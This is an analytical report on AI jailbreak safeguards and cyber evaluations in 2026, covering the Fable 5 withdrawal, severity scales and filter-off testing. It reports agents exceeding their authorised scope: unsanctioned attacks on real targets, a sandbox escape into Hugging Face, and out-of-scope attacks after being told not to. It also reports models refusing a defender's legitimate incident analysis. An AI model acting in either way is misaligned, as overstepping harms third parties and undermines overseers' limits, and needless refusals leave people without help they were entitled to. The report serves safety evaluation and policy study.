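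The developer keeps estimating the risk after launch, for instance through a jailbreak bounty, and acts if the estimate becomes too high. The safety argument therefore depends partly on how long fixes take. Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily, and neither company's account of the 2025 tests includes a measured time for fixing filters that could replace that figure.

AISI accepts that a safety case can rest on something other than safeguards. A developer might show that the model isn't capable enough to cause the harm, or society might strengthen whatever an attacker would target.

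### How long it takes to find a universal jailbreak

AISI has used the time its experts need to jailbreak a system as a rough measure of how strong the safeguards are. In December 2025, AISI reported in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But for biological misuse, the expert effort needed had risen about 40-fold between two systems released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies puts the time at about ten minutes for the older system and more than seven hours for the newer one.

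For the older system in the 40-fold comparison, Davies's team used a public attack it already knew, so the ten minutes didn't include inventing one. A company could greatly increase the time just by blocking well-known attacks. That would be a real improvement, but a smaller one than making new attacks 40 times harder to find.

The comparison also involves only two systems, which AISI doesn't name. A UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the increase as occurring "between model generations", which makes it sound more general than it is. Davies found that the latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours.

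The companies' efforts seem to explain much of the variation. In a competition that Davies's team ran with the security company Grey Swan AI, more capable models were only slightly harder to attack. Davies attributes the large gains to targeted work, such as separate classifiers and extra training. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes a similar conclusion from AISI's full report. This is indirect evidence that vendor filters matter, because it doesn't separate their effect from the effect of the extra training.

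The 2026 results concern cyber misuse. In April's system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported that AISI had developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. The jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in multi-turn agentic use. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. These jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's performance on public tests of offensive cyber skills. AISI again had inside access, including to the monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and live classifier labels.

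The earlier figures were for biology, so these times don't show that safeguards have stopped improving since 2025. OpenAI's filters also seem weaker in cyber than in biology. On OpenAI's own difficult test sets, GPT-5.6's monitors caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases. In cyber, the output check caught 79.8% of cases and the prompt check caught 74.9%. If the 80.6% includes every case that either check caught, the prompt check added less than one percentage point to the output check, and the two would have missed mostly the same cases.

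Expert time will also get harder to interpret as attacks become more automated, because a program can search for days while its operator does very little. Davies expects attackers to keep developing more sophisticated methods, so even an unchanged product might take less time to break next year.

It remains uncertain how well OpenAI repaired the safeguards on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI's report, but AISI couldn't verify the final setup because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. OpenAI said that by GPT-5.6's launch it had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected more red teaming to find similar ones. By contrast, OpenAI said it had mitigated everything the four private organisations found before launch.

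Nearly all of these claims about repairs come from the companies. AISI's statement on the 2025 work, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, confirms that the institute had in-depth access and calls the collaboration successful, but gives no figures for repairs. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing that AISI couldn't check the GPT-5.5 repair.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* described the new model as significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and internal and external red teaming. AISI could check this independently by attacking both models with the same access and reporting the hours and number of flags for each.

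## Claude Fable 5: a jailbreak, a withdrawal and a repair in June 2026

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted access to it because Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic withdrew the model for everyone, trained a new filter and brought the model back on 1 July. It argued that the jailbreak hadn't given anyone a dangerous ability they couldn't get elsewhere.

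### What happened, and when

The dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which the company published on the day the restrictions ended.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners |
| 12 June | The US government applies export controls to both models, and Anthropic suspends both for all users |
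| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 becomes available again worldwide |

The 12 June directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans as well.

The Amazon researchers had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic says the government "became aware" of Amazon's report, but doesn't say when, who passed it on, or whether Amazon had told Anthropic first. If the researchers worked only with the public release, they found the method within three days.

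### One model, two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 has filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). When a filter blocks a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic lifts the cyber filters in Mythos 5 for security teams and infrastructure providers in the Project Glasswing programme. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 lifts safeguards only in some areas, although people often describe it as the version without safeguards.

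Under this arrangement, the public release depended on the filters being good enough rather than on making the model less capable. In April, Anthropic had given an earlier model of this class only to Glasswing partners, and said it hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the filters.

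The filters looked strong in tests before launch. They kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyber tasks, although nobody tried to evade them in that test. Anthropic stopped blocked requests outright so that Opus 4.8's answers couldn't count towards Fable 5's score. An outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but Anthropic acknowledged that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial testing window.

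Anthropic reported the bounty and UK AISI's test in terms of universal jailbreaks, but considered the method that led to the withdrawal a narrow one.

### How serious was it?

Anthropic reports that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It says every model it tested could also produce the same demonstration of the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. Anthropic concludes that the method exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart and gave access only to routine defensive work.

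If those results are right, an attacker gained very little from the outputs in Amazon's report. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a commercial interest in getting the product back on sale. It doesn't say how many attempts each model needed, or whether the testers told the models where to look. Recognising a flaw once someone has pointed to the code that contains it is much easier than finding it in a large program. The comparison also covers only the outputs in the report, and the same method might have produced more serious ones if the researchers had kept going.

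The government's reasons are less clear because its quoted statements are short. *AISN #76*, a newsletter from the US nonprofit Center for AI Safety, says that the government acted on national security grounds because of the models' cyber abilities, and that Amazon's discovery reportedly prompted the decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote in a post that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The quoted part of the post doesn't explain what officials had feared.

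The known facts still support a reasonable case for acting. Anthropic had justified the public release by the strength of its filters, and within three days somebody had bypassed them for a use they were supposed to block. By Anthropic's own account, the model behind those filters had the strongest cybersecurity abilities in the world. On 12 June, officials couldn't know how widely the method would work. Anthropic said that day that the jailbreak was narrow and gave no more help than other public models, but its review of the evidence with the government and Amazon took roughly the next two weeks. A suspension would also be easier to reverse than the damage from a successful attack on a power grid or a bank, which might be permanent.

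Anthropic's own rules also partly support the government. The policy Anthropic published after the redeployment lists exploit development among the activities Fable 5's filters should block. The code in Amazon's report seems close to that category, even if weaker models could have written it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue more generally that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous when they target high-risk subjects.

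The directive was an odd response to the jailbreak, though. It applied to foreign nationals, although an American could use the same jailbreak. It also covered Mythos 5, which had no cyber filters to bypass. Both features make more sense if officials were worried about who could use the underlying model, and the jailbreak prompted them to act.

On the published evidence, Anthropic was probably right that the reported outputs did little to help attackers. The government still had good reason to treat the report as a warning about the filter.

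### Getting past a filter and gaining a capability

Both sides could be partly right because what a filter blocks isn't the same as what is dangerous. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this buffer the safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how far past that margin they go.

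| Type of jailbreak | What gets through | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Requests inside the safety margin | Usually little or nothing |
| Narrow and harmful | One specific harmful behaviour | Help with a limited task |
| Universal | A whole class of harmful behaviours | Help with many tasks |

Anthropic puts the Amazon method in the first row. For example, a user might get Fable 5 to find a bug that any good scanner would also find. The filter has failed to stop a request it was supposed to stop, but the user has gained nothing beyond what a scanner would have given them.

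An attack success rate counts harmless and dangerous bypasses equally, and comparing results with the filter on and off shows only what the filter blocks. Testers also have to run the same task on other available models and tools, with the same number of attempts, to see whether getting past the filter gave the attacker anything new.

The safety margin can also make a stricter filter look worse. If a company starts blocking ordinary vulnerability searches, every search that gets past the filter counts as a jailbreak under its rules, even though the same search was allowed the week before. Reported jailbreaks could then rise while the model gives less dangerous help.

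### What Anthropic repaired

Anthropic changed the filter by training a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. It announced no change to the underlying model and no new policy, but in practice the filter became stricter, since the new classifier blocks something that Anthropic describes as routine defensive work.

Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks Amazon's specific technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The company doesn't report how many attempts it made. It also doesn't report how the classifier did against reworded versions of the technique, which is more important for a retrained filter.

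CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is reassuring about the product, but it is little evidence about the repair, because the praise covers the old safeguards too. Anthropic gives no figures from CAISI's tests. FAR.AI later searched for universal jailbreaks and found none for Fable 5, as it reported in July in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, but the search wasn't a retest of Amazon's method.

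The switch to Opus 4.8 complicates any retest. When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it, and Anthropic's tests had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Someone who sends Amazon's prompt to the repaired product may therefore still get the vulnerabilities, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request. A harness that doesn't record which model answered could count this as a failed repair, even though the filter had worked as intended and kept the request away from Fable 5.

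Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it doesn't say how much more often. These false flags affect ordinary programmers as well as security researchers, even though the company lists debugging among the uses that its filters are not meant to block at all.

The launch figures don't provide a usable baseline either. Anthropic said in June that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers cyber, biology, chemistry and distillation together, and doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones. To measure how the repair changed the rate of mistaken blocks, Anthropic would have to run the old and new classifiers on the same sample of harmless coding requests. It can do this because it keeps all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, partly to help reduce false positives.

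Anthropic now sells a later version of the model, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2* product page. The 99% figure is for the June repair and may not hold for the newer version's filters.

### Where the 18 days went

The controls ended eighteen days after the directive. That period also included testing and an official decision, so it should not be read as the time Anthropic needed to fix a filter.

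| Part of the work | What is known | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Anthropic had trained the new classifier by 30 June | When it started, and when it had a working version |
| Verification | Anthropic and CAISI tested the safeguards | The dates and length of the tests |
| Official decision | The government approved limited use of Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June | When officials had the evidence they needed |

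Training, testing and discussions about the release probably overlapped. CAISI could have tested early versions of the classifier while Anthropic was still training the final one, and officials could have discussed release conditions at the same time. The classifier might have been ready after three days or after 17, and the published dates don't rule out either.

Mythos 5 was unavailable for 14 days before the government approved it for some US organisations. Its users weren't supposed to have the cyber filters anyway, so a better filter for Fable 5 can't have been a technical requirement for restoring Mythos 5. Most of the wait for Mythos 5 was therefore probably review, negotiation or decision-making. The same may be true of Fable 5, but its filter did need work, and the Mythos 5 delay doesn't show how much of Fable 5's wait was spent on that.

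Time to fix is measured from the date a vulnerability is reported. The date of Amazon's report isn't public, so the full time could be longer than 18 days. The end date is clearer for Anthropic's own services, where the company restored Fable 5 one day after the controls ended. Anthropic said only that the model would return to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms "as quickly as possible".

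The withdrawal also ended attackers' chance to use the weakness, after the public had been able to use Fable 5 for about three days. From then on, a slow repair kept customers without access for longer but gave attackers no more time. If a company leaves its product running during a repair, attackers can keep using the weakness until engineering and testing are finished.

Anthropic later promised to give the government earlier access to both models and safeguards, and to share new safeguards so that officials can test them independently. This could shorten the government's part of the process, because some of the verification would happen before launch. According to a reported letter from Lutnick, cited by the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks proactively and to notify the government of malicious activity. None of these commitments sets a deadline for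 an official decision.

### The proposed severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak is. Developers had no common rule for which reported jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for when to step in. Shortly after the redeployment, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

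The rating depends on four scores, which Anthropic defines as follows:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score is for output at the level of a cyber expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or offensive tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
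- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero.

The reviewer scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, scoring stops and the report is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the reviewer adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Further judgement can raise that level but can't lower it. Reasons to raise it include a particularly dangerous output, a weakness with no quick repair, and a weakness that combines with other known weaknesses to make each other worse.

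One of Anthropic's examples uses Log4Shell, a critical flaw made public in December 2021 in very widely used logging software. Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to find this flaw, which no other tool could have found at the time. In December 2021 the capability gain would be high, so the reviewer would go on to the other scores. If the technique found only Log4Shell, breadth would be zero. The remaining two scores would depend on how much skill the technique took and whether it was public. The reviewer could then raise the total, because a new critical flaw in widely deployed software is one of the listed reasons for doing so.

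If the same jailbreak produces the same answer today, it adds no capability, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell. Its rating is CJS-0, however easy or well known the technique is. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases, and only the available tools have changed. At the other end of the scale, Anthropic gives CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026).

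By the same rule, Amazon's report would probably be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. That rating would depend entirely on the comparison, so a reviewer who doubted it would have to score the other three factors too. A reviewer who stopped at the first score might also miss flaws that become usable only when combined with another attack. The flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent looked unusable until CAISI combined them in this way.

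Measuring against available tools also means that if one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, the capability gain from jailbreaking every other company's models falls. The lower rating would be correct, because an attacker has less reason to bother with the better-protected products. But it could let every company postpone repairs on the grounds that the same help is available from a competitor.

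### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released version 1.0 of a similar framework for cyber jailbreaks. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, lists the framework's four factors as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. These closely match Anthropic's four. The Forum plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks and is taking public comments until 21 December.

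Business Standard describes capability gain as the "new or restricted capability" that a jailbreak unlocks. Read literally, this could include something the vendor blocks but other tools offer, which is what Anthropic says happened with Fable 5. Under Anthropic's draft, however, such a report scores zero. The newspaper may have paraphrased loosely, but companies would need to agree on the definition before comparing their ratings.

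Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the Forum's proposal to CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System that security teams use for software flaws. The commentary *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* defends the general idea, arguing that nobody will ever eliminate all jailbreaks, so organisations need a standard way to decide which to deal with first.

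### Which reports a company would fix first

Suppose a company receives three reports in one morning. The examples and numbers are invented.

| Report | Attempts that work | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | Bugs that free scanners also find |
| B | 60% | Help with many kinds of attack, from a prompt already posted online |
| C | 5% | One unknown critical flaw in widely used software, by a difficult and confidential method |

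A company that ranked A, B and C by attack success rate would put A first and C last. Under Anthropic's draft, B would come first and A would be CJS-0. C would score low on breadth, ease and discoverability, but the reviewer could raise its rating because of the flaw it had found. Engineers would then work on B and C before training a filter to stop A, which would risk blocking more harmless coding.

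In June, something like A got the most urgent treatment possible. If both sides had agreed on the scale and on the evidence for capability gain, Anthropic might have repaired the filter on an ordinary schedule while Fable 5 stayed on sale. With agreement on the scale alone, they would still have argued about the scores, and officials who distrusted Anthropic's tests would have needed time to run their own.

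Anthropic says it will use the scale to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one attackers are already using to devastate a power grid, it promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, describes the scale as Anthropic's measure of the impact of reports to its new bounty programme on HackerOne.

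The discoverability score in such a programme could encourage researchers to publish their techniques. A technique reported privately may get a lower rating than the same technique posted online, which is reasonable as an estimate of immediate danger because fewer attackers know about it. But if the rating also determines how soon the company acts, a researcher whose report has waited for weeks can move it up the queue by publishing it. A maximum repair time for confidential reports would reduce that temptation.

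## Cyber tests with filters off and the testers who may run them

Anthropic's severity scale depends on what a jailbreak lets an attacker do. Evaluators find this out in advance by running dangerous tasks with the vendor's filters switched off. In the summer of 2026, several cybersecurity tests of this kind reached real computers and people. Other testers had no way to switch the filters off, and the filters blocked their legitimate work.

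### What a test without filters measures

Cyber tests often give a model one long task that needs hundreds of steps, such as taking over a simulated company network. If a filter blocks one step, the model may fail the whole task and score the same as a model with no ability. Before its launch, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of cyber tasks with its filters on, although it has the same underlying model as the highly capable Mythos 5.

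Testing a model with its filters off shows what it can do, but the public can't use the model in that configuration. In December 2026 UK AISI published a test on Zero Energy, a simulated network with strong security controls and no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate below about 78% would be unlikely to succeed in all 12.

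That is strong evidence of ability under the test's conditions, which were easier than those of a real attack. No security team was watching, some standard Windows protections were off, and a configuration error let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended.

The test also can't show whether a customer could get the public product to do the same thing. In OpenAI's earlier test of GPT-5.6 Sol, a jailbroken model solved 83% of cyber tasks with blocking off and 10% with it on. Quoting only the 83% would have overstated the jailbreak's success rate on the product about eightfold. AISI thinks that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results, so a score without filters isn't an upper limit on ability either. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168 in computing, which would deter few attackers, so more depends on the safeguards.

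### AISI's 122 runs in July

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test that AISI ran with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. To compare a new simulated network with an existing one, AISI ran seven models on them, 122 times in total. It also gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took action against real people or organisations outside the simulation. AISI counted 19 of these unsanctioned actions.

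| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions. But it said that several came close to causing harm, and that people being careful, rather than a technical barrier, had prevented it.

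Mythos 5's rate of going out of bounds in the table is about seven times GPT-5.6 Sol's, but that ratio isn't reliable because the runs weren't independent. Most of the out-of-bounds actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used things it had left behind. AISI had also misconfigured the instructions in some runs, so the agent believed it had to exceed its scope to solve the task. The misconfiguration can't fully explain the behavior, since some agents also exceeded their scope when they had everything they needed. The figures show that these models can go out of bounds without anyone asking them to, but they don't give a rate that would apply elsewhere.

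They also don't show what would have happened with the classifiers on. The developers could get a rough answer by running their classifiers over the saved transcripts and marking the first step that each would have blocked. The results would be more informative about the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol than about Mythos 5, because Anthropic already lifts Mythos 5's cyber filters for approved partners. AISI says neither model is commercially available in the configuration it tested.

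### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

AISI later tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra for similar behaviour, again with the cyber classifiers off but this time entirely in simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model completed an attack on simulated software outside the test's scope.

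| Model | Runs with a completed out-of-scope attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Unclear instructions may explain some of the 29.2%. Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply left the decision to the model, which sometimes treated this as approval. AISI then changed the instructions to explicitly limit the test to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets, which is harder to explain as a misunderstanding.

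AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. A model that detects signs of a simulation may attack more freely because nobody can get hurt, or behave better because someone is probably checking. The real rate could therefore be higher or lower than 29.2%. Comparing the three models avoids only some of this uncertainty, since a newer model may be better at recognising a simulation.

OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this kind of activity. Measuring how often they do would require repeating the runs with the classifiers on. AISI thinks isolation and monitoring may also be needed.

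### Filters as containment

Vendors mainly describe cyber filters as protection against customers who ask for harmful things. The same filters can also stop an agent that starts doing harmful things unasked, because the classifier checks the text regardless of whether a customer asked for it. Switching the filters off for a test therefore removes a protection for anyone the agent can reach, leaving only the test environment to contain the agent.

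In three sets of tests that came to light in July and August, the environment failed to do this.

| Test | Internet access | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal cyber benchmark | Restricted, but the models got out | Models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face |
| AISI's 122 runs | On deliberately | 19 unsanctioned actions |
| Tests by Irregular, a security company working for OpenAI | On by mistake | A model broke into a real website |

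OpenAI (2026) says it ran the internal benchmark without its production classifiers, on models with reduced cyber refusals, to estimate the models' maximum capability. In the Irregular case, the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. The model had been told it had no internet access, and appears to have mistaken the site for part of the simulation.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised tighter internet controls, live monitoring of tests, and a review of test design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, about nine weeks after the incident, reports that it had made these changes and could resume most testing. This is one of the few repairs in this field with a known start and end, although AISI was repairing its own test environment and not a filter.

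In the Zero Energy test, AISI still tested with the safeguards off, but also without internet access. This is probably better than leaving the vendor's filter on as a precaution. Almost everything an agent does in a cyber test looks like an attack, so the filter would either end the test or raise alarms constantly. A network control acts on where the traffic is going, which is what separates an authorised attack from an unauthorised one.

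Isolation can fail too, which is why monitoring matters. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, and Irregular and AISI both made configuration mistakes. In July, AISI shut the runs down within about an hour of the first alert, but by then the activity had been going on for up to three days.

OpenAI imposed stricter controls on its own infrastructure and accepted that they would slow its research. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs then. In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI (2026) also promised to review how it handles outside testers' requests for lowered safeguards or internet access. The review was to cover the agreed scope, isolation, monitoring, and the conditions for stopping a test. A developer that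 agrees to switch off its classifiers should at least know whether the agent will be online, so agreeing the scope may need the most attention. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes ambiguities in how each side had expected the internet-enabled tests to run.

### Researchers with ordinary accounts

Most researchers can't ask a company to turn off its filters or suspend its bans. They use ordinary accounts, so they face the same filters and bans as attackers. OpenAI suspended bans for AISI in 2025, but a graduate student doesn't get this exemption by default.

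*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. Without warning or explanation, it repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its images copied existing work. Replacing accounts can cost hundreds of dollars, and a company may also block the researcher's credit card and email address.

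The threat of suspension affects which systems people study. Longpre and colleagues say that much of the research uses Meta's Llama models partly because researchers can run them locally, without an account that could be closed. This may help explain why Llama 2 appears in so many of the filter studies, including ones published in 2026. Longpre and colleagues also describe researchers choosing milder attacks to avoid trouble. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and they note that it leaves out anyone who was put off the work altogether.

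Filters can also block a tester before a test begins, when the tester asks a hosted model to write attacks or harmful test questions. Microsoft's fine-tuned attack model and FAR.AI's jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro avoid this problem, but a small team may not have a similar model.

### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues ask companies to make two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company wouldn't sue anyone who does research in good faith and follows its disclosure policy. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise the researcher's account, and it would offer an appeal and restore accounts it wrongly suspended.

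In return, researchers would test only the systems in scope, report flaws promptly and respect users' privacy. They would withhold the details for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or keep them confidential if publishing them would break the law. The legal promise covers only civil claims, so it wouldn't protect someone who generated illegal images during a test.

Deciding who counts as a researcher is hard. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether someone was acting in good faith, which gave their critics little security. Longpre and colleagues propose that universities, nonprofits or a public body approve researchers in advance, with each institution responsible for any misuse through its access keys. The alternative is an independent review after a suspension. OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include model safety research after seeing an early draft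 of the proposal.

Companies reasonably object that anyone developing a jailbreak can claim to be a researcher, and that the prompts look the same either way. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on what the person actually did, so a malicious user would gain nothing from the claim. Judging conduct afterward works well for research on bias or copyright, but less well for weapons or cyberattacks, because the person already has the answer by the time anyone reviews the case. OpenAI also relies on bans to catch people who set off many flags while developing an attack, and exempting some accounts would weaken that safeguard. Approving researchers in advance seems better for the most dangerous subjects.

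A safe harbour also leaves the filters on, so a researcher still can't tell which layer stopped an attack. Longpre and colleagues list this as a difficulty of studying closed systems.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 follow-up by Longpre and co-authors, proposed standard reports for the flaws researchers find, disclosure programmes that cover more than traditional security bugs, and a way to send one report to every company it affects. When the same jailbreak works on several products, shared reporting could help companies fix it sooner, since each would otherwise have to discover it separately.

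### When filters blocked the defenders

Hugging Face had to investigate the July break-in before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. It wanted language models to help reconstruct the attacker's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says it first tried leading models through commercial APIs. The requests included large amounts of real attack material, and the providers' safety guardrails blocked the requests because the guardrails couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

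OpenAI's models carried out the attack with their filters off, while filters on other hosted models delayed Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own hardware.

"Guardrails" could mean filters, the models' own refusals or both. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face identified the models in a later report as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and said they "refused a large part of that work". A filter is a likely cause for Fable at least, given its stricter cyber classifier and the blocks that FAR.AI recorded that summer. But nobody has published logs that show which layer was responsible.

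Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it lost, but the delay was probably short, since it says the AI-assisted analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It could switch quickly because it had the hardware and staff to run a large model itself, which many companies under attack would lack. The substitute, GLM-5.2, was also somewhat weaker. UK AISI found that it performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But running it locally kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside Hugging Face's systems.

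Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a model they can run themselves, and to check it before they need it. It doesn't conclude that hosted models should have no filters.

### Who gets approved access

Companies mainly address this problem by relaxing the filters for approved users. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) announced a programme to give customers working on cyber defence different levels of access to its models' stronger abilities. OpenAI was then still deciding which abilities to reserve for approved users. It said that no single kind of safeguard would be enough because defenders and attackers often rely on the same knowledge and techniques. In May 2026 it released GPT-5.5 Cyber as a limited preview for security professionals only, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

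Anthropic's equivalent is Project Glasswing, which gives security teams and infrastructure providers Mythos 5 with the cyber filters lifted.

Approved users are still subject to some monitoring. Anthropic keeps all traffic to models of this class for 30 days. OpenAI says it monitors for malicious cyber activity across every product that uses its frontier models. It may respond by blocking an answer, sending the request to a less capable model or passing the case to a human reviewer. OpenAI presumably monitors approved users in some form too, because it would otherwise have no way to notice a stolen account.

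These customers also take on some of the risk that AISI took in July, because they run capable agents with fewer filters, often on networks connected to the internet. AISI warns that agents with privileged access may cause harm by going beyond their authorised scope, even when nobody intends to misuse them. The approval process checks customers' intentions, but such a check wouldn't have prevented AISI's incident. A company that relaxes its filters should therefore probably also ask how the customer will contain the agent.

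There is little evidence on whether approved access speeds up repairs. OpenAI says it added Hugging Face to its programme so that the company could rapidly improve its defences, but it gives no times. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, when its forensic analysis was already running on GLM-5.2, and OpenAI announced the access on 21 July. These dates suggest that approval can come too late for the first hours of an investigation, when a blocked request does the most harm, though it can still help with later repairs.

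Even AISI needs permission to test models, because it has no legal power to make a company share one (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. In a letter that month, AISI said that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. In October the UK's AI minister said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't name all of them.
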